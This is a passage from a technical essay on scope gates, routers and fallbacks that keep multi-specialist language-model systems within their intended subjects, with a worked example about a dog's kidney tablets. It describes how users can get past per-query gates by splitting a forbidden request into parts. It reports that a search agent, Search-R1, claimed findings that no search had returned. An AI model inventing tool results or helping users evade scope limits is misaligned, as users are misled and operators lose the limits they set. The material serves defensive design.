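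The question about the dog's kidney tablets shows why these signs may mislead. No specialist covers it, but the router gives health a high score, so a gap in coverage looks like confident routing. Mars recognises part of this problem, noting that distance measures work badly for queries close to a known domain, and that several specialists may agree on an unsuitable answer. Router scores alone probably can't identify the type of failure. Builders can identify it in testing, where they know which specialist, if any, should receive each query.

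The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. If the wrong specialist can recognise the mistake, the system can try another. If no specialist is suitable, trying them all only gives the system more chances to accept a query it should reject.

### Letting the specialist decline

A specialist can act as a second check by declining queries that the router should not have sent. It may have information that the router lacks, such as which database fields exist. *EARS* (Xie, Lu et al., 2026) tested this in an assistant for Shopify merchants. As the orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 delegates requests to specialists fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B. The study covers two of these specialists, one that selects groups of customers and one that answers questions about a shop's performance.

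Xie and colleagues trained the specialists to decline a query for any of four reasons and to explain each refusal to the orchestrator. Their examples show what the customer specialist did before this training.

| Reason for declining | Request | Output before training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Customers who might want to buy shoes wholesale | Searched for people who had viewed products tagged "wholesale" |
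| Insufficient input | Buyers of French horns, trombones or trumpets | Guessed at product tags and misspelt two of them |
| Missing capability | Men aged 30 to 50 | Searched for customer tags that said "male" and "30-50 years old" |
| Misrouting | People who visited several times but never bought anything | Selected everyone with no orders and ignored the number of visits |

In the request for men aged 30 to 50, such an error reached the user. The search found nobody because Shopify, for privacy reasons, doesn't provide age and gender filters, and the assistant told the merchant that no such customers existed. After training, the specialist reported that the filters were unavailable, and the assistant could suggest other criteria. Misrouting and missing capability also match Mars's two cases, so the orchestrator can use the specialist's explanation to determine whether another specialist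 might help.

To create training data, people first labelled 600 requests that the specialists could handle and 602 that they should decline. Xie and colleagues used these labels to refine the instructions for four language models, which then labelled a larger set of real requests. A request counted as one to decline only if all four models chose the same reason. The joint decisions matched the human labels 93.1% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the best single model. Both figures may be too high, because they come from the same 1,202 requests used to refine the instructions.

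The final training set had 13,853 examples, of which 1,086 showed the specialist declining. Training raised the share of correct responses on a test of 4,000 requests from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without further training, raised it only to 70.5%.

Nearly all the gain came from the customer specialist, whose responses were correct in substance 82.7% of the time after training, up from 61.9%. The shop-performance specialist stayed at about 75%. It had little to gain from learning to decline, since fewer than 2% of its requests called for a refusal, compared with 23.8% of those sent to the customer specialist.

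A program checked whether each output was in a valid format, and GPT-5 judged whether it was correct. On 1,050 requests labelled by experts, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 88.3% of the time. When it passed a response, they agreed 82.4% of the time, and it passed 77.8% of the responses they considered correct. According to the paper's appendix, Xie and colleagues adjusted GPT-5's instructions using a set of 1,050 labelled examples. If this was the same set, GPT-5 may be less accurate on new requests.

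GPT-5 was also one of the four models that labelled the training data. The specialists may therefore have learned to decline the requests that GPT-5 would label as ones to decline, which would favour them in the test. A separate trial with human judges makes this less of a concern. In June 2026, experts assessed responses to 2,000 randomly chosen requests from real use and rated 84% of the new system's responses successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing system.

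The human judges also assessed the second check, in which specialists decide whether to decline a request. Of the requests the specialists declined, 93% were ones they should have declined. However, they declined only 70% of the requests they should have, and tried to answer the other 30%. Together with the overall accuracy of 93%, these figures imply that about a fifth of all requests called for a refusal, and that the specialists wrongly declined only about 1.3% of the rest.

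Building the check into the specialist also saves money. Xie and colleagues estimate that a separate language model judging 10 million requests a month would cost about $90,000 a month. Automatically labelling the 13,853 training examples and training the specialists had a one-time cost of $3,293, which apparently excludes human labelling.

The test provides little evidence about completely unrelated questions, because the requests had already reached a business specialist inside an e-commerce assistant. What the orchestrator does after a refusal is a separate design decision.

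### Checking the answer

A specialist can decline an out-of-scope query only if it recognises it as one, and a user can word the query to prevent this. VALID, a method by Emde and colleagues, checks the answer instead, using a narrow model trained from scratch to limit a more capable one.

The capable model $L$ receives the user's prompt $x$ and proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens. A small guide model $G$, trained only on in-domain text, calculates how probable that answer is without seeing the prompt. The system returns the answer only if

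$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN,$$

where $k$ sets the strictness. If the answer fails, $L$ can try again, up to $T$ times in total, after which the system abstains.

This rule limits how often the system can give any particular answer. On each attempt, $L$ proposes $y$ with probability $L(y\mid x)$, and $y$ passes only if that probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the probability that the system returns $y$ is therefore at most

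$$T\,2^{kN}\,G(y).$$

The prompt doesn't appear in this limit, so it holds even for prompts designed to make the system misbehave.

Suppose $k=2$ and the system makes one attempt. If $L$ gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1 and $G$ gives it 0.05, the ratio is 2 per token. This is below the limit of $2^2=4$, so the answer passes. For a ten-token answer on another subject, $G$ might give each token only 0.01. If $L$ still gives each token 0.1, the ratio is 10 and the answer fails. No prompt can make the system give that answer with a probability above $(4\times0.01)^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$.

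Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer news and medical questions. When they set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain text, the limit was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the out-of-domain samples. The medical system used Llama 3 8B with a guide model of 184 million parameters, and its out-of-domain examples were questions and answers on non-medical subjects. With the threshold that best separated the two groups, it rejected 99% of the out-of-domain answers and 1% of the medical ones.

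Stronger guarantees require a stricter threshold, which rejects more correct answers. Without any limit, the medical model answered 73.4% of the questions in a standard test correctly. When the probability of each answer in the out-of-domain test set was limited to at most $10^{-5}$, the check accepted correct answers to 66.7% of the standard test questions. With a limit of $10^{-10}$, it accepted correct answers to 47.7%.

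The guarantee covers only one exact sequence of tokens at a time. A model can word the same forbidden advice in a huge number of ways, and their combined probability may be much higher than that of any single wording. Emde and colleagues say they can't calculate a limit on this combined probability in practice.

One suggested limit is about $10^{-9}$, for a system with ten requests per second whose operator can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year. At about 315 million requests a year, this limit allows any one forbidden response about 0.3 times a year, but a list of 1,000 forbidden responses could produce up to 315 a year in total. The actual number may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't show this.

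The guide model also can't tell whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that may answer "once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that is a normal answer to a question about tax reports. The question about the dog has the same problem, since "twice a day with food" looks like ordinary medical advice. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, which would give the guide model the word "dog" to use.

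### When two checks multiply

Suppose a router accepts 10% of unmatched queries and a specialist, tested on the same queries, also fails to decline 10%. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both checks. But the correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both accept})=P(\text{router accepts})\times P(\text{specialist accepts}\mid\text{router accepts}).$$

The last term equals 10% only if the specialist's errors are independent of the router's. Out of 1,000 unmatched queries, the router accepts 100. If the errors are independent, the specialist accepts 10 of those, for a combined rate of 1%. If it accepts 60 of the 100 because the same words mislead both models, the combined rate is 6%. If both models make exactly the same errors, all 100 get through and the combined rate is 10%, the same as with the router alone.

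Mars argues that several experts will often err together because the same vocabulary misleads them, but gives no measurements. Even without that link, a mix of easy and hard queries makes errors coincide. The invented router from the section on test sets accepted 2% of far queries and 48% of near-scope ones. Suppose the specialist has the same rates, and its errors are independent of the router's within each group.

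| Unmatched queries | Number | Accepted by the router | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 500 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Near-scope | 500 | 240 | 115.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 115.4 |

Each check accepts 25% of the 1,000 queries overall, so if the two checks were independent, both would accept an average of 62.5 queries. The actual number is nearly twice as high because the queries that pass the router are mostly also hard for the specialist. The second check still removes more than half of the router's false acceptances.

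Two checks can also refuse more valid queries than one. If each refuses 10% of valid queries, together they refuse 19% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they refuse the same queries. Overlapping errors make the second check less useful, but they also mean it refuses fewer additional valid queries.

If specialists are good at declining queries outside their scope, builders may be able to loosen the router's threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, WideMLP accepted 26.67% of GQR-Bench's unmatched queries and routed 93.67% of the valid ones correctly. If the specialists then declined 70% of the accepted unmatched queries and 1.3% of the correctly routed ones, as the figures from Shopify would suggest, the system would accept 8.0% of unmatched queries, and 92.5% of valid queries would reach the right specialist and get an answer. At its strictest published threshold, WideMLP alone accepted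 8.75% of unmatched queries and routed 84.49% of valid ones correctly.

This calculation shows how much a second check could help, but its rates come from unrelated systems. Shopify's 70% covers requests that an orchestrator had already passed to the specialists, so we don't need to assume independence within that system. Specialists behind WideMLP would receive different queries and might catch a larger or smaller share of them.

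Builders can measure the overlap by giving both checks the same unmatched test queries, including those the router refuses, and counting how many both accept, separately for near and far queries. If the overlap is high, giving the second check different information is more likely to help than repeating the same kind of classifier. For example, a specialist can consult its list of available functions, or a guide model can examine the answer. Either may still miss the question about the dog, so the test needs to include it.

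## Handling queries that match no specialist

When a router for law, finance and health rejects the question about the dog's kidney tablets, the system still has to reply to the user. Builders can choose among five fallbacks, which differ in their drawbacks for the user and in whether they preserve the limit the gate was meant to impose.

| Fallback | Cost to the user | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
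| Refuse and state the scope | No answer, but the user can look elsewhere at once | Preserves it |
| Ask a question | An extra step, wasted if no specialist fits | Preserves it if the gate also checks the reply |
| Pass to a person | A wait | Preserves it for the models |
| Send to the nearest specialist | Possibly a confident wrong answer | Overrides the gate |
| Send to a general model | Usually none, beyond the risk of a wrong answer | Removes it for every query the gate refuses |

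A refusal is more useful if it states the system's scope. A user who reads that the system covers human health but not animals can call a vet, while one who reads only "I can't help with that" may reword the question and try again.

Asking the user to clarify works best when the query is ambiguous. "How many tablets should he take?" may be about a child or a dog, and the user can settle that in one word. No reply would bring a query about neural networks into scope, so asking only delays the refusal. Builders can have the router ask when it can't choose between specialists and refuse when the query looks unmatched. Lee's confirmation band is a narrower version, where the user approves or rejects a proposed action. The gate should score the reply together with the original query, because a user who rephrases may leave out the word "dog".

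Passing queries to a person takes a lot of staff time. If 1,000 of 10,000 queries are unmatched, as in the earlier comparison of thresholds, WideMLP at its strictest setting would send staff about 912 of them, along with up to 1,396 valid queries, depending on how many of its in-scope failures are refusals. At five minutes per query, staff would need 76 to 192 hours. The operator also has to decide whether staff may forward a query to a specialist by hand.

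Sending the query to the nearest specialist cancels the abstention, so the false acceptance rate returns to 100%. Some systems, such as AgentGate, do something similar when a component fails. If AgentGate's first stage fails and the list of candidate agents isn't empty, a fixed rule calls an agent. If the second stage doesn't name a valid agent, the router picks the agent whose description best matches the query's words. Cheng and colleagues added these rules to make the router more robust, but a scope gate should refuse the query when a component fails.

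### Clarification in Scriptorium

Pirmoradi, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *Scriptorium*, describe a library search system with seven agents for jobs such as formatting references or finding gaps in a group's evidence. Unless the user names an agent, GPT-5 reads the message and returns either one agent with a confidence score or a request to clarify. If the score is below 0.7, the system asks a question that lists all active agents.

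GPT-5 estimates this confidence itself, and Pirmoradi and colleagues don't report how often a choice scored 0.7 is right. They are still planning their user study. The routing instructions allow the router only to delegate or ask for clarification, so a request that suits none of the seven agents should also produce the list, and the user then has to work out that nothing on it fits.

GPT-5 receives only the current message, to keep the group's documents out of the routing step. If a user replies "the second one", the router doesn't have the list the reply refers to. The router described in AWS Labs' *Classifier overview* avoids this problem by reading the conversation history across all agents.

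Scriptorium also refuses some requests before any model runs and tells the user what is missing. The summarising agent requires an attached document, and the agent that connects different people's research requires activity from at least two people. But a user who names an agent bypasses the 0.7 threshold, and these fixed checks cover only what the workspace contains, not the subject of the request.

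### Why a general fallback removes the limit

Suppose none of the specialists can write malware, and the gate correctly rejects a request for it. If rejected requests go to a general model that can write malware, the system can still write it. The general model may refuse the request, but then the limit comes from its own training rather than from the gate.

A better gate doesn't solve this problem. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 unmatched queries at two of WideMLP's published thresholds.

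| Threshold | Queries reaching a model, refusal as fallback | Queries reaching a model, general fallback | Queries sent to the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 267 | 1,000 | 733 |
| 0.99 | 88 | 1,000 | 912 |

With a general fallback, the stricter gate sends 179 more unmatched queries to the model most able to answer them.

Sending unmatched queries to a general model may be what the operator wants if the specialists are there to save money. The general model also answers valid queries that the gate refused by mistake. But the gate can't send it only those queries, because it can't distinguish them from the ones it was right to refuse.

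A stronger model can help route a query without answering it. When AgentGate's confidence is low, it passes the routing decision to a larger remote model. This would still limit the system to its specialists' scope if the remote model could only choose a specialist or refuse. But AgentGate also lets its router answer directly, including when no agent is suitable, so the router itself serves as a general fallback.

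General models may also answer questions that lack necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that they often gave definite answers to incomplete questions. In one example of such a question, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating its weight. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Those models are now old, but more recent evidence also shows capable models answering when given nothing to support an answer.

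### What routing frameworks do by default

Agent Squad, a framework for systems of agents, sends a query to a generalist agent if its classifier selects no other. This way, users always receive a response, according to AWS Labs' *Orchestrator overview*. If developers turn this setting off, the system asks the user to rephrase the query instead. AWS Labs notes that rephrasing may lead to a more accurate choice of agent but requires more effort from the user.

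The vLLM Semantic Router also has a default model for requests that match none of its rules. The example default in vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) is "general-assistant", and a sample configuration from vLLM uses gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model. The router's Fusion feature runs a panel of models on one request. If a request explicitly asks for Fusion but matches no Fusion rule, it gets an error instead, unless it supplies its own panel, according to vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026).

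LiteLLM requires anyone who sets up its auto router to choose a default model, which receives every request that matches no route.

Aurelio's Semantic Router lets the developer decide how to handle queries that match no route. According to Aurelio's guide *Routers*, version 0.x returns "None" when no route clears its threshold. In Aurelio's example, a router with routes for politics and small talk returns "None" for a query about the language model Llama 3. Aurelio explains that developers can calibrate the version 1.0 router so that the threshold applies to the probability that the chosen route is right. They could use that probability in Chow's rule if new queries resemble those used for calibration.

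Three of the four tools therefore send unmatched queries to a default model unless the developer configures them otherwise. That makes sense for choosing among general models by cost or quality, but it is the wrong default for a scope gate. In Agent Squad, changing one setting fixes this. With LiteLLM or vLLM, an operator could probably replace the default model with a small program that always returns the same refusal.

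### When an agent receives the refusal

In a system with an orchestrator, a refusal may go to another language model instead of the user. The Shopify specialists, for example, send their reasons for refusing back to the model that delegated the request. That model may stop, try again or answer the query itself.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested these reactions in search agents, language models that look up passages before answering. They used 257 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 300 from HotpotQA. Each agent tried every question twice, once with the full Wikipedia index and once after the researchers removed the passages containing the answer. It could search up to eight times per question.

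Ordinary search tools return irrelevant passages when the answer is missing. In the main test, the tool instead refused every search for an unanswerable question, with a message that the index might not contain the information. In another version, the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". The table shows how often six of the seven agents abstained on unanswerable questions, averaged over the two datasets.

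| Agent | Irrelevant passages | Irrelevant passages, instruction in system prompt | Refusal with explanation | Refusal with explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

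Qwen3-32B usually stopped after one search. Qwen3-8B retried more on HotpotQA, averaging 4.1 searches after explained refusals compared with 1.4 after irrelevant passages, but it then almost always gave up.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. When refusals came with an explanation, they answered 39% of the unanswerable questions correctly and about 43% incorrectly. Sonnet often tried other searches first, averaging 4.3 searches on Natural Questions instead of 2.2. Opus searched no more than usual.

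Search-R1, a model trained to search, kept searching after refusals and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning included a finding it had never received. After four refusals in a row, it claimed to have found that Polonius was the father of Laertes, which is true in *Hamlet* but which no search had returned.

The explained refusal doesn't forbid answering from memory, so Sonnet and Opus weren't necessarily disobeying it. But they also mostly ignored the advice to answer "unknown", and an instruction in the system prompt had more effect. They may give tool text less authority than operator instructions, which would protect them against malicious web pages. The study doesn't test this explanation.

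The wording strongly affected how often the other agents abstained. On average, the two Qwen models and Haiku abstained 79.5% of the time after a bare code for "no result", 83.7% after the explanation and 92.5% after the explanation with advice. (The paper describes these as averages for two agents, but they match the results for three.) They abstained only 29.2% of the time when a warning appeared above the irrelevant passages, compared with 24.4% for the passages alone. The scoring relied on matching text, so the true rates of wrong answers are probably somewhat lower than reported.

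A correct answer from memory may be welcome from a search agent, but when the router is a scope gate it is a failure, because the system has answered a query that the gate refused. If an operator needs a firm limit, telling the orchestrator about the refusal isn't enough. The program that runs the orchestrator should end the request itself or check the final answer before the user receives it.

These refusals were also always correct, which no real gate can match. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a lightweight detector that predicted from search scores whether a search had failed. It refused at least once on only 16% of Qwen3-8B's unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B abstained on about 26% of each. A language model used as a judge caught 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, respectively, but it also wrongly refused searches for 28%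 and about 35% of the answerable ones.

### Requests with several parts

A tenant who asks, "My landlord won't return my deposit, and do I owe tax on the interest?" needs both the legal and the finance specialist. A softmax router might give each about half the probability and abstain, although both parts of the question are in scope. Separate gates can both accept the question, but the system still needs a way to use two specialists.

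Scriptorium's router must choose exactly one agent. When several rules match, the vLLM router uses only the one with the highest priority, although builders can write a rule for a combination they expect. Aurelio has a function that returns several matching routes with their scores, so a program could call more than one specialist.

AgentGate can write a plan that uses several agents, but its evaluation provides little evidence of how well this works. Its plans matched the correct ones in 80.75% of cases, compared with 78% for simple rules and 86% for ordinary tool calling, even though tool calling usually chose the wrong kind of action. Most test requests probably need no plan, so a method can score well by producing none.

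If only part of a request is in scope, the system should answer that part and say which part it left out. It therefore has to split the request and apply the gate to each part. A gate that scores the whole text may accept a long legal question with one sentence about neural networks at the end, and the legal model may then answer both parts.

Splitting can also remove context that the gate needs. A user might ask, "My dog has kidney disease. Is my landlord allowed to ban him, and how many tablets should he take?" This request contains a legal question and a veterinary one. If the second part becomes "How many tablets should he take?", the health gate may accept it because the text no longer shows that "he" is a dog. Each part should therefore keep the details it depends on. Splitting also makes a false rejection more likely. If the gate accepts each valid part with probability 0.9 and its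 errors are independent, it accepts all of a three-part request only 73% of the time.

### What a series of queries adds up to

Suppose the finance specialist is allowed to give general information but not personal investment advice. A user asks how 60-year-olds usually divide their savings between shares and bonds, then which funds have the lowest fees, then how much cash a retired person should keep. Each question is in scope, but the answers together amount to a personal investment plan. A gate that checks one query at a time can't detect this, and users can exploit this by splitting an out-of-scope request into several queries.

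The search study also tested the most that a detector judging single searches could catch, by having the tool refuse only when removing the answer had changed that search's results. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 78% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 72% of those from HotpotQA, compared with 91% and 97% when the tool refused every search.

Giving the gate the conversation history helps, but it can cause new errors. After five legal questions, a query that matches no specialist may look more like a legal question than it would alone. Builders could score the latest query and the whole conversation separately and refuse if either is out of scope. This still misses a series of queries spread over several conversations, unless the operator links those conversations.

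### Monitoring accepted and rejected queries

Operators can estimate both kinds of error by labelling separate samples of accepted and rejected queries. Suppose a router accepts 8,500 queries in a week and rejects 1,500. People label 200 from each group and find that 8 of the accepted queries were unmatched and 50 of the rejected ones were valid.

| | Share of sample | Estimated weekly number |
|---|---|---|
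| Unmatched queries that the router accepted | 4% | 340 |
| Valid queries that the router rejected | 25% | 375 |

The router accepted about 340 unmatched queries and correctly rejected about 1,125, so it missed 23% of them, even though they make up only 4% of accepted queries. The 375 false rejections are a quarter of all rejections but only about 4% of valid queries. The estimate of 340 is rough, since finding 8 errors in a sample of 200 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 170 to 650. A larger sample of accepted queries would narrow this range.

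The rejection rate is cheaper to track because it needs no labels. If $\pi$ is the share of unmatched queries, $b$ the rejection accuracy and $r$ the false rejection rate, then

$$R=\pi b+(1-\pi)r.$$

If 10% of queries match no specialist ($\pi=0.10$), and the router rejects 90% of those ($b=0.90$) and 5% of the rest ($r=0.05$), it rejects 13.5% of all queries. If that rate rises to 22%, the share of unmatched queries may have doubled, or the false rejection rate may have risen from 5% to about 14%. Only labelled queries can show which happened. A steady rejection rate doesn't prove that the router is working well, because near-scope queries that it accepts don't raise the rate.

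Error rates can also change with the user or agent sending the queries. Chandradevan and colleagues set their lightweight detector's threshold using Qwen3-8B's searches. On answerable questions from Natural Questions, the detector caused false refusals in 5.4% of Qwen3-8B's attempts but 13.6% of Haiku's, probably in part because Haiku searched more often. They advise operators to calibrate the detector for each agent and monitor false refusals.

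AWS Labs recommends regularly reviewing cases where the router selects no agent to find gaps in coverage or improve the classifier. Grouping rejected queries by similarity makes this easier, but people should read a sample from each group before acting. A group of valid legal questions in unfamiliar wording means the router needs improvement, while a group of questions about pets may justify a new specialist.

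Whether a group of unmatched queries justifies building a new specialist depends partly on cost. Suppose no specialist covers pets, so staff answer 300 pet questions a month at £4 each. A veterinary specialist would cost £20,000 to build and £300 a month to run, and would handle 70% of the questions. It would save £540 a month and take about three years to pay for itself. With 1,500 questions a month, it would take about five months.

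The count should include pet questions that the gate wrongly accepted, and it may still understate demand because users who are refused often won't ask again. The operator also needs enough reliable answers to test the specialist, and someone has to decide whether the system should cover the subject. Adding a specialist also widens the system's scope, but only to a subject that the operator has chosen and tested.

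## Judging whether the router is itself a general model

A scope gate for law, finance and health has to recognise legal questions in any wording. It also has to notice that questions about dogs, operas and neural networks belong to none of its specialists. This suggests an argument that no system of specialists can do without a general model:

1. Users may ask about anything.
2. To route or refuse a query, the router has to recognise what it asks.
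3. Recognising what any query asks, on any subject, takes general understanding.
4. A model with general understanding is a general model.

If the argument is sound, an operator who chose narrow models to limit what the system can do has put a general model in front of them.

"General" can mean three things: a model may be able to recognise any request, answer any request, or deliver its answers to users. A model can have the first ability without the second, or the first two without the third. For example, a hospital receptionist can send a patient with chest pain to cardiology without knowing how to treat her. A retired cardiologist in the same job would know how to treat her, but couldn't do so if he were only allowed to hand out department numbers.

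The argument's premises are about recognising requests, but an operator who wants to limit the system cares mostly about answers. A router might recognise every request and still be unable to answer any of them. In practice, routers often have both abilities, because many of the best ones are large language models that could answer the query themselves.

### How much understanding routing takes

Users of a public chat box may ask about anything, but a system that receives its input from a form doesn't face that range of questions. The date specialist is one such system, and the parser in front of it needs no understanding.

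For typed questions, a gate still doesn't have to recognise everything users might ask about. It has to detect that a question about *The Magic Flute* falls outside law, finance and health, but it needn't identify the subject as opera. WideMLP, which only weighs the words in a query, rejected 91% of GQR-Bench's unmatched queries at its strictest threshold. Near-scope queries are harder, since the gate can refuse the question about kidney tablets only if it detects that the patient is a dog. A gate therefore needs the most understanding just outside each specialist's scope and much less elsewhere. Some knowledge of meaning seems necessary, because Lee found that abstention needed an encoder even where keyword search was enough for selection.

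Research on routers that choose among general language models shows how well a router can work with little understanding. These routers try to predict which model will answer a query well for its price. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) tested a nearest-neighbour router, which uses BERT to convert each query into numbers and finds the 100 most similar queries in a stored set. The router then picks the model with the best record on those queries, allowing for cost.

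This router averaged 52.7 across ten text benchmarks on a measure that combines quality and cost. Random choice scored 40.4 and perfect choice 64.9, so the router closed about half the gap. A simple linear model did slightly better, at 53.1, and several far more complex networks did worse. The nearest-neighbour method has no trained parameters of its own, so its knowledge of language comes entirely from BERT. Li expects it to perform poorly on unusual queries that have few neighbours and on tasks that combine reasoning from several fields.

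*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Nearest-neighbour routing came within 0.4 percentage points of the best method on each benchmark. The choice of encoder also made little difference, from the small MiniLM to a language model with half a billion parameters. For eight of the methods, combining ten times as much training data with larger encoders and fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

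Yet the best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that picks a model with a correct answer whenever there is one. More than half of this gap came from queries that only a few of the models could answer. On those queries, the routers kept choosing the models that were strongest on average, because they had learned little about what a particular query requires.

Some routers respond mainly to the topic. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three routers trained on people's preferences between answers. Each chose between GPT-4o and a weaker model. The routers sent 92% to 100% of simple programming problems and 98% to 100% of one-step sums to GPT-4o, although the weaker model could answer them just as well. One of the routers was built on Llama 3 8B, which could probably do such sums itself. A router may therefore have general abilities that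 its decisions don't use.

In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (October 2026), Wang, White and colleagues reported similar behaviour in six commercial routers. They tested 14 settings, and none was more accurate than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Most of the routers sent nearly all questions from one source to the same model, and their choices were at best weakly related to difficulty. The researchers work for a company, Fastino Labs, and their own router did no better than random choice either.

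Routing by topic instead of difficulty is a fault in a router meant to save money, but it is most of what a scope gate has to do. These studies suggest that a small encoder can route by topic. They provide little evidence about near-scope queries, because they didn't test whether the routers could refuse a query that suits no model. On GQR-Bench, which does test refusal, prompted models with fewer than about a billion parameters did badly, and scores hardly improved above 12 billion.

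The premise that recognition takes general understanding is partly right, because the encoders behind these routers learned from text on many subjects. But an encoder such as BERT can't write an answer, so it is general only in the requests it can recognise.

### Fodor's input problem

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about the human mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor proposed that perception and language depend on modules, specialised systems that each handle one kind of input. Some evolutionary psychologists later extended the idea to the whole mind, including reasoning. Fodor rejected that extension and, in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), raised what philosophers now call the input problem.

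Suppose a mind has one module for reasoning about social exchanges and another for reasoning about physical objects. Each should work only on its own kind of situation, so something has to tell the two kinds apart. If a single mechanism does this, it must handle both kinds and is therefore less specialised than either module. If each module has its own detector, something must supply each detector with the right inputs, which raises the same problem again. The regress ends only at a mechanism that takes in everything. The senses could be that mechanism if every social exchange had a distinctive look or sound, but social exchanges don't, so recognising one seems to take thought.

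Clark Barrett replied in *Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* (2005) that nothing has to sort the inputs. An enzyme meets many kinds of molecule and acts only on those that fit its binding site. Modules could work the same way, with each one having access to a common pool of information but processing only what matches its requirements. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the mind consists largely of modules, gave a related answer in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). On his account, perception broadcasts its results to many modules at once, and those that can use the results respond.

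Some routers already use this design. Expert Gate, for example, gives each specialist its own gate, so no component has to know about all subjects. Near-scope queries are still a problem because a gate can accept a query that only resembles the ones its specialist handles, much as an enzyme can bind a molecule that resembles the right one.

Fodor's argument shows at most that the sorting mechanism is less specialised than the modules it serves, so it supports the generality argument less than it seems to. A router for law, finance and health is less specialised than a legal model, but it may have no information about any other subject. Such a mechanism would be enough for Fodor, because a single unspecialised mechanism refutes the claim that the mind consists only of modules. An operator can accept one if it can't answer questions. A scope gate can also leave a query unassigned without identifying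 its subject.

Barrett's reply doesn't fully apply here either. Enzymes are separate molecules, but gates often share an encoder that learned from text on every subject, and they can be narrow only because that encoder is broad. A word-based classifier trained from scratch is more like an enzyme, but it is also more likely to miss the dog.

Quirke and colleagues cite Fodor's 1983 book in support of systems of specialist models. But the modules in that book pass their results to a central system that isn't modular, so Fodor's picture of the mind fits a system with a general model at its centre at least as well as it fits a system of specialists.

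### Routers that predict which model will succeed

Some newer routers do more than recognise a topic. In *Models Under SCOPE*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether each candidate model will answer a query correctly and how long its answer will be. (Their router is unrelated to the SCOPE study that tested gates on banking queries.) The router receives each candidate's results on five similar questions from a fixed set of 250, then writes about 239 tokens of reasoning followed by its prediction. A formula then picks a model by weighing predicted accuracy against predicted cost according to the user's preference. To add a new model, the operator only has to run it once on the 250 questions.

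This could be a step towards a router that solves problems itself, since one way to judge whether a physics problem is too hard for a model is to work through it. The results suggest that such reasoning contributes little.

| Version of the router | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no similar questions shown | 53.5% |
| Untrained, five similar questions shown | 59.4% |
| Trained without written reasoning | 75.1% |
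| Trained with written reasoning | 77.0% |

Training produced most of the improvement, and written reasoning added about two points. But in mathematics, chemistry and history, the version without written reasoning made better predictions.

When set to favour accuracy, the router picked a model that answered correctly on 75.0% of the test questions, compared with 73.0% for the best older method. The reported percentages fit a test of 252 questions, which would make the difference only five questions. The advantage was larger, 50.8% against 42.0%, on harder questions with candidate models that the router hadn't seen in training. The nearest-neighbour router in this study got only 35.7% on the first test, worse than random choice, which conflicts with the results of Li and of Lu and colleagues. That router also spent about a quarter as much as random choice, so its settings may have favoured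 cheap models.

Cao and colleagues built their router from Qwen3-4B, a language model that can answer many questions, and the router probably still has much of that ability. In this respect it is more general than a nearest-neighbour router. An operator who wants a limited system would have to decide whether better predictions justify using such a model as the router.

A model with greater general ability isn't necessarily a better router. In *ACE-Router*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 15,000 synthetic examples to choose among many similar software tools, using the conversation so far. To compare routers fairly, they had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, carry out the task after each choice.

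| Router | MCP-Universe | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity, best version | 43.6% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 46.1% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 47.4% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.8% | 46% |
| ACE-Router | 53.4% | 60% |

The trained router outperformed general models that are presumably much larger. Some of its lead on MCP-Universe may come from familiarity, because its training included tools from that benchmark. Judging by the scores, MCP-Mark had only 50 tasks, so the 14-point gap between ACE-Router and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be seven tasks. Even so, the results give operators little reason to assume that the most capable model available will route best.

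### Orchestrators and the pressure to grow

Orchestrators also divide tasks, give instructions or combine answers. Two from the company Sakana AI help show which part of this work requires general ability. Both direct the same seven language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

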